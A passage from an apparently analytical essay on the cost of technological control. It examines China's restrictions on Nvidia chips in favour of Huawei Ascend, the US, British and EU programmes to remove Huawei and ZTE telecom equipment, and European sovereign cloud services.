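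The United States therefore imposed most of the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's best. Its export controls also account for part of the rest, because they keep advanced chipmaking machines from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, and restrict supplies of high-bandwidth memory. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes on its most advanced process are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. China chose only to rely on the weaker chips when it could have had H200s.

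The gap in years between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's can also overstate the delay to developers, who can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind, since the Ascend 950 is slower than a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the gap was about two years.

### The quantity given up

Chinese developers often could not buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many users V4-Pro could serve, and that the model's price should fall substantially once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems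 in volume.

As in Alder's case, quantity is a better measure than price during a shortage. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the arithmetic power of all the chips Huawei would make in 2026. Adding them to Huawei's output would have increased the year's supply 1.7-fold, which equals about four months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The Chinese government could have removed that much of the shortfall.

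Four months is a rough estimate, and it is probably too high for most firms, because they already owned Nvidia chips and some rented more in data centres abroad. But the American licences may have covered as many as a million H200s, which would make the supply 2.1 times as large and raise the estimate to almost six months. The Hong Kong stock is the safer basis, because those chips already existed and Chinese firms wanted them.

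Chinese firms wanted H200s despite the price. Two of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs match an H200's arithmetic performance for $40,000 in total, so a firm that paid $107,000 for an H200 would be paying 2.7 times as much. This could mean that Ascend chips are much worse at the firm's work than their specifications suggest, or that the firm couldn't get enough of them, but we can't tell which from an asking price alone.

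### Why training suffers more than inference

Training a large model uses thousands of connected chips. Each calculates its part and exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle. The software must also keep all the chips working together for weeks. Nvidia has refined its software, CUDA, for well over fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers describe it as unstable, poorly documented and prone to frequent crashes. A crash can stop an entire training run, whereas a crash during inference loses some users' requests. A chip with a cost ratio of 1.2 on paper can therefore fail completely at training.

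Inference has two stages that suit different chips. In the first, prefill, the model processes the user's whole input at once, and arithmetic speed matters most. In the second, decoding, it produces the answer piece by piece and has to read its stored parameters again for each piece, so memory bandwidth matters more. The 950DT ties with the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, so the penalty for decoding should be small.

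Figures that DeepSeek published in December 2026 roughly support this. They compare a newer model, V4.1 Flash, serving real users on Ascend chips and on an unnamed rival's chips. Each Ascend card handled 33% as much work as a rival card in prefill and 42% as much in decoding, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). If an Ascend card cost half as much as the rival card, as in Epoch AI's comparison, k would be 1.5 for prefill and 1.2 for decoding. Users would barely notice the longer wait for the first word, which was typically 277 milliseconds on Ascend and 205 on the rival's chips.

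DeepSeek also avoids much of the prefill work, where Ascend chips are weakest, by reusing stored results when a new request repeats text it has already processed. It did this for 97.2% of input on the Ascend system.

Better software has reduced the penalty further. DeepSeek tested a method on both companies' chips that lets the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, so slower connections matter less. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong earlier methods. DeepSeek has since released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), so other firms can benefit. Shan and Patel, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

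### Whether the exemptions followed the cost

In July 2026, Chinese officials offered firms H200s for training but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This is what we would expect if officials were weighing the capability they were giving up. Analysts told Feng the aim was to temporarily ease a bottleneck in frontier training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Each firm also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, which directed the exemption to the work where Chinese chips fall furthest short.

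Two other rules fit less well. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres applied to all new projects, whatever work they would do. Regulators also steered most of the H200s to Hong Kong, so they controlled where firms used the chips as well as what they used them for. Both rules make more sense if officials also feared having American hardware on the mainland, or wanted to keep the mainland market for Chinese suppliers.

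The exemptions were also small. The 200,000 H200s that officials might approve had less than a quarter of the arithmetic power of Huawei's 2026 output, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by November. That is enough for a serious training run, but far too few for a company that also wants to experiment widely. Officials seem to have known where the restriction did the most harm and to have relieved only part of it.

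### Electricity subsidies as compensation

Firms using Chinese chips also complained to regulators about electricity costs, because most of these chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Local governments in provinces with many data centres, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, responded by cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to 50%. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reports that centres using foreign chips do not qualify.

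Blablová and Rahman's figures imply that a 910C uses about 24% more energy per calculation than an H100 and about twice as much as a Blackwell B200. If 910C users paid half as much for electricity, their electricity cost per calculation would be lower than the H100's and about the same as the B200's.

But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A 910C drawing its full 700 watts for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs just under $2,000, and the largest subsidy saves the firm about $1,000, or 4% of the chip's price. Cooling would increase the saving somewhat. The subsidy could offset a cost ratio of about 1.04, so even if the ratio is only 1.2, the firm still bears most of the penalty. The subsidy also doesn't reduce delay.

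The subsidy is still useful evidence, because local governments paid it from their own budgets. Firms complained about the cost, and officials judged the subsidy worth paying to keep them on Chinese chips.

### A large price or a bounded one

China's conduct supports two very different estimates of how much AI capability it would give up for independence. The first is that it accepted a large loss. It left 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong while its developers were short of computing. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. DeepSeek, the country's most celebrated AI company, lost months. The government also had good reason to fear dependence, because the United States had cut off the H20 with immediate effect in April 2025 and could do the same with the H200.

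The second estimate is much lower because it assumes that the government mostly insisted on Chinese chips for inference, where k was perhaps 1.2 to 1.5, and relented where insisting would have meant giving up much more. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia when Ascend chips could not train R2, officials allowed H200s for training when the shortage became severe in 2026, and local governments paid part of the electricity bills when they rose.

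The lower estimate better fits the kinds of work the government protected, since it has never made a leading developer use Chinese chips for a frontier model that those chips could not train. The higher estimate better fits the number of chips allowed in, because officials kept refusing most of the H200s even after admitting that firms needed some. According to The Straits Times, officials also worried that a flood of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry, and they cited a cybersecurity risk. Some of the four months was therefore given up for an industrial policy that the government might have pursued even if it had not feared being cut off.

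We also don't know how the government would have responded to a moderate training penalty. Its choices show that it would impose a k of about 1.2 on inference but would not insist on a training run that failed outright. A training run that succeeded at twice the cost falls between the two, and V5 may be such a case. Liang has told investors that using more Chinese chips for training is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. If V5 trains slowly or expensively on Ascend chips and officials still turn away H200s, the higher estimate will gain a good deal of support. But Nvidia would first have to resume shipments for officials to have any H200s to turn away.

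## Finding who bears the cost: removing Chinese telecom equipment

Chinese officials imposed most of the cost of avoiding Nvidia chips on firms such as DeepSeek, and local governments repaid a little of it through cheaper electricity. Western governments also had to decide who would pay when they ordered phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The US government eventually agreed to reimburse small carriers. The British government paid operators nothing but gave them seven years to comply. The European Union is still arguing over how much removal would cost and how quickly operators must do it.

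The cost ratio k is not much help here, because an operator's best alternative is to keep equipment it already owns. Compared with that, almost the whole price of the new equipment looks like a cost of control. But the operator would have had to replace the old equipment eventually. If base stations (the radio equipment on phone masts) last ten years and an order makes an operator replace them three years early, the operator loses about 30% of their useful life, so the order costs it roughly 30% of the replacement price. Most published figures give the whole price and so overstate what governments and operators gave up.

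### The security case and the operators' case

Governments fear that companies with obligations to Beijing could let it use their equipment for surveillance or sabotage, as The Next Web's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B* (2026) explains. This concern doesn't require proof that Huawei has ever done either, because a network depends on its supplier for software updates and spare parts for many years, and a supplier that behaves well now could still do harm in a future conflict. Britain had another reason for concern in 2020, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from much of its chip supply and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for whatever components Huawei used instead.

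The operators object mainly to cost and disruption. Rural American carriers had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap and worked well. In 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, then head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, told Congress that nearly 40% of the carriers in its removal programme could not afford to replace their equipment. Sbeglia Nin's *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* reports that some might have to shut down, and that in some regions they were the only mobile provider. In Europe, the chief executives of 17 operators warned that removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks and interrupt service. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to spread the warning, publicised it in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

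Both sides could be right, since a serious risk can be expensive to remove. Rosenworcel used the operators' argument to support the security case, pointing out that a carrier that cannot afford to finish the work leaves the suspect equipment in place. An order therefore provides less security than its text suggests if those who must pay for it cannot carry it out.

### The United States orders removal and pays later

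In March 2020 a new law required the FCC to list dangerous equipment and set up a programme, soon called "rip and replace", to reimburse small carriers for removing it. That September the FCC published its first estimate of the cost, $1.8 billion, based on carriers' reports. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December, so it seems to have intended to cover roughly the whole cost.

The Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025) reports that carriers applied for $5.6 billion in reimbursement, and that in July 2022 the FCC put the reasonable cost of all eligible applications at $4.98 billion. That was almost 2.8 times the first estimate, which had been rough. Equipment and labour also became more expensive during the pandemic, and a carrier that expects the government to pay has little reason to estimate low.

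The FCC approved 126 applications from 85 small carriers and other organisations, each with no more than two million customers. It could reimburse only 39.5% of each one's approved costs, but they still had to remove all their Huawei and ZTE equipment, which left them about $2.8 billion short. Many had already begun removing equipment because they expected the government to repay them. Half said they could not finish without full funding, and by November 2024 the FCC had granted 132 deadline extensions at least partly because of the shortfall (Neenan 2025, *FCC Moving to Seek Rip and Replace Cash from U.S. Treasury*).

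For nearly two and a half years, Congress neither cancelled the order nor paid for it. We can infer that it was willing to impose the cost on small carriers but not yet willing to cover it from the federal budget. As with the order to Alder, the carriers' spending during those years is weak evidence of how much they valued removal.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning licences for a band of radio spectrum. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised each small carrier's allocation to 100% of its original approved estimate. The June 2026 auction brought in $3.572 billion, and by September the FCC had repaid the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

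The Next Web notes that this closed most of the gap without new money from Congress. Taxpayers still bore the cost, because Congress could have sold the same licences and kept the proceeds. The winning bidders did not bear it, since they received licences in return.

Even with full funding, Level 3, a network company too large to count as a small carrier, received only the leftover money, which covered 29.79% of its approved costs. The small carriers' allocations are based on 2021 prices, so they must pay for any later increase. They also had to finance the work themselves while Congress delayed.

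The government has so far paid much less than $4.98 billion. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That is 30% of the $4.98 billion and less than Congress appropriated in 2020. The sum will rise because carriers can submit invoices for months after they finish, but $4.98 billion is best read as what the government was prepared to pay.

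Some of Congress's willingness to spend came from other motives. Members who represented rural voters had reason to keep local phone networks running, whatever they thought of Huawei. Shortly before the 2024 law passed, officials also disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several large American phone companies. The break-ins did not depend on Huawei equipment, but they may have made Congress more willing to spend than it had been in 2022.

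### Whether full funding sped up the work

Most of the increase in finished projects after the new money arrived comes from how the FCC counted. Recipients had certified 13 of the 126 projects as finished by December 2025, and 53 by June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares these two numbers.

| Date of count | Projects finished | What the count includes |
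|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 5 | Operators that had completed the programme |
| November 2024 | 36 | Certified projects, plus five that carriers said were finished |
| December 2025 | 13 | Certifications still valid after the new funding |
| December 2025 | 26 to 36 | Certifications, plus projects that carriers said were finished |
| June 2026 | 53 | Certified projects |

The FCC counted fewer projects as certified in December 2025 than had been finished in late 2024. The new funding allowed carriers that had already certified their work to do more, and they then had to certify again. The FCC therefore left most of the old certifications out of its count, according to a footnote in its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025).

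In the same document, the FCC estimates that carriers had finished the work for 21% of applications, or about 26. According to another footnote, this figure includes both the certified projects and 23 recipients that had reported finishing but not yet certified. That total would be 36, or 29%, and the FCC does not explain the difference. Depending on which figure is used, the actual increase by June 2026 was between 17 and 27 projects, well short of 40.

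Carriers finished roughly 3 projects a month between January and November 2024, when they were still receiving 39.5% of their costs. From December 2025 to June 2026, they finished 3 to 4.5 a month. Full funding may have sped up the work somewhat, but the counts are weak evidence that it did. They do not rule out a large effect either, because the carriers that finished early probably had the easiest projects or the most money.

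The effect of the money is even harder to separate from the effect of the deadline. The law gives carriers one year from their first payment to finish. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026), the FCC's first payments of the new money, on 8 May 2025, also started a new one-year period. Carriers had ten days after the deadline to certify their work, so many certifications were bound to arrive shortly before the June count.

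Deadlines alone had not been enough. Carriers' earlier deadlines fell between November 2024 and June 2025, and the FCC extended most of them because the carriers lacked money. By December 2025, no carrier still cited a lack of funding as an obstacle. But even after the money came, equipment took time to arrive. Pine Telephone, a small carrier, waited until December for some equipment it had ordered in February and April 2025. We would expect completions to rise about a year after the funding if carriers had been waiting for money to place their orders.

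Some delays had causes other than money. On 1 May 2026, a week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months. Half blamed late supplies, seven blamed permits and three blamed the weather, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). According to the FCC's order granting the extensions, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), Union Telephone said that permits for work on federal and tribal land typically took 15 months, longer than the year the law allows for the whole job. The order also reports that another carrier had to wait for a migratory bird to leave its nest on a tower, and that Viaero, a Colorado-based carrier, was short of power equipment partly because AI data centres were buying so much of it.

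The FCC expected these extensions to be the last, but it granted four more in June. Eltopia, one of the carriers that received an extension, said late reimbursement from the FCC was delaying its new equipment (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In September, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) again described extensions as recently granted.

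The best explanation is probably that full funding allowed the poorer carriers to finish, equipment orders and permits determined how long the work took, and the deadline determined when they filed the paperwork. Level 3, which must finish by May 2027 with less than a third of its costs covered, will provide a partial test. If it meets that deadline, that will suggest that a large company can carry out an order without full compensation, but not that a small one can.

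Counting finished projects also understates the security gained. A project counts as finished only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, destroyed it and installed a replacement. Several carriers that received extensions had already removed all their Chinese equipment. Advantage Cellular was waiting for its last three pieces of new equipment, and Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had cleared 41 of its 42 sites. But Viaero alone accounts for 22 of the 126 applications and does not expect to finish removing its Huawei equipment until the end of 2026.

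### Britain gives operators time instead of money

In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks, the central systems that route traffic and hold customer data, and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave Parliament an estimate for each step. The January cap would delay 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. The ban on new purchases would add another year and up to £500 million. Removal by 2027 would add further delay and hundreds of millions of pounds. He expected a total delay of two to three years and a total cost of up to £2 billion, which leaves at most about £500 million for the removal.

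The removal was cheap partly because it was slow. BT, which owns the country's largest mobile network, had asked for at least five years and ideally seven, and the government gave it seven. An operator would have replaced much of its equipment in that time anyway. BT said it could meet the stricter July rules within the £500 million it had already expected to spend on the January cap. Dowden warned that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of disrupting mobile networks.

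The government did not compensate the operators. It later announced £250 million to encourage new equipment suppliers, but that money would not pay to replace the operators' existing equipment. The cost also fell unevenly. BT, Vodafone and Three had bought heavily from Huawei, while O2 had bought little. This gave O2 a competitive advantage and limited how far the other three could raise prices to recover what they had spent. Customers also waited longer for 5G, a loss that would not appear in any operator's accounts.

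Dowden's figures are the government's own forecast, made while it was defending the decision. They are still evidence of political will, since the government went ahead while publicly expecting a bill of up to £2 billion and a long delay. But operators would pay that bill, so for the same reason as in Alder's case, we cannot assume that ministers would have spent £2 billion of public funds.

Operators have missed some deadlines. The government made the removal legally binding only in October 2022, when it also postponed the January 2023 deadline for removing Huawei from the core by 11 months, to December 2023. BT missed the later deadline too. The final deadline is now about a year away, and it will show whether operators can remove the equipment without public money.

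### The European Union disputes the bill

The EU began by advising member states, in its 5G toolbox of January 2020, to assess the risk of each supplier and restrict risky ones in sensitive parts of their networks. Each government decided how far to go. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude suppliers, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Sweden had banned Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks in 2020. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks but leave most of the equipment on masts in place.

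The differences make more sense when we consider who would have paid. The Next Web reports that Chinese companies supply an estimated third to 40% of Europe's 5G infrastructure, and that Germany and Spain have led the resistance to an EU-wide ban because they fear the cost and Chinese retaliation. A ban costs little in a country whose operators bought from Ericsson or Nokia. Sweden is also home to Ericsson, so its ban may partly reflect industrial interests as well as security.

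In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make removal mandatory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Commission, or at least three member states, could ask for an EU-wide risk assessment. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, operators would have up to 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their mobile networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

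The Commission estimated that mobile operators would spend €3.4–4.3 billion on removal in each of the three years, or about €10–13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, put the cost at €30–40 billion in an estimate commissioned by seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Orange (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*).

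Most of the disagreement is about which networks to count. The Commission counted only mobile networks, whereas GSMA Intelligence also included the lines that carry traffic between sites and the equipment for fixed broadband.

| Part of the network | Commission | GSMA Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | €10–13 billion | €16–22 billion |
| Transport between sites | Not counted | €9–12 billion |
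| Fixed broadband | Not counted | About €5 billion |
| Total | €10–13 billion | €30–40 billion |

The industry's figure for mobile networks alone is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the Commission's, not three times. This comparison is fairer because the 36-month limit applies to mobile networks. The larger total would matter if the EU later required removal from the other networks too.

Both bodies have an interest in the result. The Commission wants governments to adopt its proposal, while the operators want them to weaken it. GSMA Intelligence had the better data, drawn from the internal records of operators with nearly half of the EU's mobile connections. In the American programme, approved costs came to almost 2.8 times the first official figure, which is a reason not to trust the lower estimate. But the FCC has approved claims for less than a third of those costs, so it would also be a mistake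 to treat any estimate as a final bill.

Neither estimate necessarily measures what operators would lose. If they had to replace equipment with a ten-year life three years early, the industry's estimate of €16–22 billion for mobile networks would imply a real loss of about €5–7 billion. The loss would be larger if much of the equipment is new.

Member states have since softened the proposal. In September 2026 their governments drafted a more flexible deadline that would take account of the security risk, the condition of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters. In late November they reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, attributes this change to fear of economic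 retaliation from Beijing. In June China had objected at the World Trade Organization to both that power and the rules on high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

A later deadline saves operators money, while dropping the country designation mainly protects exporters and other businesses that China might punish. Neither the Commission's estimate nor the industry's includes those businesses' losses. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis criticised dropping the designation, arguing that failing to name hostile states could weaken the EU's influence.

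Under the current draft, EU regulators could still ban individual companies such as Huawei, and the law is not yet final, so this is not a refusal. But the member states have shown that they want a less costly version than the Commission proposed, even though the operators would pay most of the cost.

### What compensation changes

The three cases give us different kinds of evidence about willingness to pay, because the deciders used different people's money.

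| | Main estimate | Who produced it | Who pays | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.98 billion | Carriers, with FCC approval | Federal government, after leaving small carriers about 60% until 2025 | One year from first payment, often extended |
| Britain | Up to £2 billion | Government | Operators | Seven years |
| European Union | €10–13 billion, or €30–40 billion | Commission, or GSMA Intelligence for seven operator groups | Operators, under either estimate | 36 months, perhaps longer |

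The United States is the only case where the government put up most of the money itself, so it is the best evidence of what a government would give up for control. But this evidence is limited, because the largest American carriers had hardly any Huawei equipment. If they had used a lot of it, the bill might have been many times larger, and we don't know whether Congress would have paid it. European governments are closer to that situation and have been more hesitant.

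Compensation also seems to affect what operators ask for. In the United States, trade associations for small carriers named funding as their main problem and warned that networks could "go dark" without it. Once Congress paid for the removal, these carriers had little to gain from fighting the order. BT asked for time and largely got it. European operators, who can expect neither full reimbursement nor seven years to comply, are contesting the proposal itself. Their size and political influence may explain some of this, but they also have much more to gain from weakening the rule than a carrier that the government will reimburse.

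A longer deadline can reduce the cost of removing equipment, which loses value every year anyway, but it also prolongs the risk. Britain allowed Huawei equipment to stay on masts for seven years after deciding that it was unsafe to buy more. Reimbursement removes cost as an excuse for delay, but the American carriers still had to wait for steel, antennas and permits.

A government that imposes a safety tax on AI developers would face a similar choice. It could probably order a rich developer to bear a moderate cost without compensation, as Britain did with BT. A small developer might be like a rural carrier, unable to comply until someone else paid. Britain's seven-year wait would be less attractive for AI. It lets old telecom equipment wear out, but AI developers would spend those years building more capable systems without the safety measure.

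## Checking whether control was obtained: sovereign cloud services

A government that rents a sovereign cloud may pay extra for control and never find out whether it got any. Whether a foreign authority could read the government's data or shut down its service depends on contracts, company ownership and software that the government mostly cannot see. The removal of Huawei equipment is much easier to check, because a carrier can show the FCC that the equipment is gone from its masts.

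Cloud customers rent computing and storage over the internet instead of running their own servers. In Europe, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google have around 70% of the market, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for a proposed EU law on cloud computing. European buyers fear that US authorities could obtain their data or order an American company to stop serving them. Some sovereign clouds protect against only one of these risks.

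### Four kinds of control

"Sovereign cloud" has no common definition, as Whyman notes in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. A buyer can mean any of four things by it, and each usually costs more to provide than the one before.

| What the buyer gets | What it adds | What remains exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored locally | Data stay in the country or the EU | Orders to a foreign provider, and cut-off | An American cloud's ordinary European data centres |
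| Local staff, or encryption keys that the customer holds | Fewer people abroad can run the service or read the data | Orders to the foreign parent company | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud |
| A local legal owner | No foreign parent to receive an order | Loss of software updates | S3NS and Bleu in France |
| Independence from foreign software | The provider can maintain the service itself | Foreign chips and other hardware | Scaleway in France, STACKIT in Germany |

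The examples in the middle rows come from *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), which examines what American technology companies sell as "sovereign" services. AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud separately from its other data centres and employs only EU residents to operate it, but still owns it through German subsidiaries. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Bleu is a similar French venture built on Microsoft's cloud.

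A locally owned cloud still depends on the company that writes its software. When Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many data centres run on, users reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%. A European owner could not have protected a VMware-based cloud from those increases.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* turns these distinctions into a scale for the Commission's own purchases, from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. A SEAL-2 service would keep running if its provider lost access to foreign technology, but it would get no updates or security patches, so it would become less safe each month. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law and enough European expertise to keep the service going. SEAL-4 allows no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU, which the Commission considers unrealistic today because European clouds need foreign chips. A service's overall level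 is the lowest it reaches on any of eight objectives, so a service with excellent encryption can still rate low because its owner is foreign.

### Why local storage does not answer the CLOUD Act

Since 2018, the US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act has required companies under the jurisdiction of American courts to hand over data in criminal cases wherever they store it. Investigators need legal process, which for the contents of communications means a warrant based on probable cause, but they do not have to involve a European court. Moving a customer's data from Virginia to Frankfurt does not change the company's obligation, so laws that force data to stay in a country do not remove it. The act can also apply to a European company if it does enough business in the United States to come under American jurisdiction.

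Another American law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the government compel American communication providers to help it watch foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities.

The danger may be smaller than this suggests. Whyman notes that the US Justice Department's policy is to ask the customer for data before asking the cloud company. Amazon says that no request has led it to disclose to the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States. Amazon has an interest in saying so, and its record is better evidence about ordinary criminal cases than about a serious political conflict.

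Encryption offers some protection without a change of owner. If only the customer holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted data. This works well for stored files, but software usually has to decrypt data to process it. A customer that runs applications or AI models in the cloud therefore needs further safeguards.

Holding the keys doesn't stop a provider from cutting off service. In May 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions, which shocked European governments. The month before, Microsoft had promised to contest any order to suspend its European services and to keep a copy of its source code in Switzerland. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, companies that make such commitments implicitly admit that they remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

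### What the sovereign versions cost

The evidence on price seems contradictory. Meinhardt and colleagues say American companies' sovereign clouds are more expensive and complicated to run than their ordinary ones. But the European Commission cites research by Leitmotiv Digital that found that European providers charge a fifth to a tenth of what the dominant companies charge for computing resources.

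These comparisons use different baselines. A sovereign version of an American cloud offers much the same services as the ordinary version but adds extra staff, separate equipment and audits, so it should cost more. A European provider may rent out a basic server cheaply but offer fewer services to run on top of it. OVHcloud and Scaleway each offer around 80 services, while Amazon offers around 200. The main gaps are in ready-made AI platforms, integrated data analysis, and "serverless" computing, where the provider manages the servers and the customer supplies only code. A customer can fill these gaps by combining several providers, but has to pay staff to make the parts work together.

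A server at a fifth of the price therefore doesn't make k 0.2 for finished work. k could be close to 1 or below it for the services European businesses use most, such as email, file storage and databases. It will be higher for an application built around an American company's AI platform, and it is undefined if no European provider offers a substitute.

Getting the same work done with a European provider probably costs more than the price of a server suggests. If European providers supplied the same output for a fifth of the price, customers of American companies could cut their bills by 80% by switching. Some may not know about the cheaper offers, and others are locked in. American providers charge customers to move data out, and their own data formats make switching harder. They also attract start-ups with free credits, worth up to $100,000 at AWS, $150,000 at Microsoft and $200,000 over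 two years at Google. But lock-in probably cannot explain why so many buyers would decline an 80% saving.

Providers' costs help separate the price of sovereignty from the price of a cloud. One European provider told the Commission that its range of sovereign services required an investment of €1.5 billion, including hardware. Another expected to spend €20–40 million to adapt services it already sold. The second figure is closer to the extra cost of control, because the first covers a whole cloud, most of which customers would need anyway. However, the second figure comes from an anonymous company's business plan. Amazon's planned €7.8 billion investment in its European Sovereign Cloud, like the €1.5 billion, covers a whole cloud.

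We cannot calculate k from the Commission's own contract without an ordinary cloud provider's offer for the same services. The contract only sets a limit on spending, of €180 million over six years, or an average of €30 million a year.

### Moving two applications

A buyer that already uses an American cloud also has to pay to leave it. The European Commission describes two real applications, without naming their owners, and estimates the work needed to move each to a sovereign cloud.

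The first costs about €2 million a year to run on a large commercial cloud. Moving it to a sovereign service would take two people six months, half of it spent adapting the application and the rest on infrastructure and security. At the roughly €500 a day that the Commission uses elsewhere, the work would cost about €110,000, which adds about 1% to the annual cost when spread over five years. If the sovereign service were 20% more expensive, the buyer would pay an extra €400,000 a year, 18 times what the move adds per year.

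The other application was harder to move. It holds 1.5 billion records, receives more than 100 million visits a year and depended on proprietary software. Its owner chose to replace that software with open-source alternatives, which meant rewriting code while keeping the same performance. The Commission puts the work at about 8,000 hours, which would cost about €500,000 at the same rate. This gives the owner some independence from its software suppliers as well as its cloud provider.

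Neither application contains personal data, and the second contains only public documents, so protection from the CLOUD Act does little for their owners. They benefit mainly from being harder to cut off. A hospital moving patient records would gain more, but it might face stricter tests and a longer move.

The Commission notes that moving to a sovereign cloud costs about as much as moving to any other cloud, and that customers often switch when a contract ends. So only the cost of moving earlier than planned counts toward the price of control, as with telecom equipment that was due for replacement.

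### What buyers say and where they spend

European buyers strongly favour sovereignty in surveys. Whyman cites a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in which 78% of companies thought Germany was too dependent on American clouds and 82% wanted large cloud providers from Germany or Europe. The European Commission cites another survey, in which 84% of European cloud users were using or planning to use sovereign cloud services.

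Their spending has not followed. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission wants it to reach 30% by 2035, but in its most optimistic scenario the share reaches only 17%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

The respondents may have been sincere despite this gap. The 84% includes companies that only plan to buy, and American companies also sell services they call sovereign. A bank that rents AWS's European Sovereign Cloud could count towards the 84% but not the 15%. The Bitkom questions that Whyman cites cover what companies want but don't mention a price, so the answers don't give even the rough upper limit on spending that a stated willingness to pay would.

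Market share is an imperfect measure too. It includes spending by American companies in Europe, such as Netflix, which relies on AWS for its core systems. It also leaves out servers that organisations run themselves. The Commission estimates that 70% of public-sector uses are not in the cloud, and an office with its own servers may already have more control than a sovereign cloud would give it. The whole market is also growing quickly, so European providers' sales are growing quickly even though their share has stayed at 15%.

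The sellers' forecasts are better evidence. Every provider the Commission consulted expected its sovereign services to attract sensitive work that is not yet in the cloud, and none expected them to replace services it already sold. Providers have an obvious reason to predict high demand, so their forecasts are more credible for not counting on existing customers to pay for an upgrade.

### From certification to a proposed law

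France has one of the strictest cloud rules in Europe. Government bodies and companies that it considers critical must keep their most sensitive data on services with a certificate called SecNumCloud. To get the certificate, according to Whyman, a provider must be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU law. Google and Microsoft responded by licensing their technology to French-owned ventures, S3NS and Bleu.

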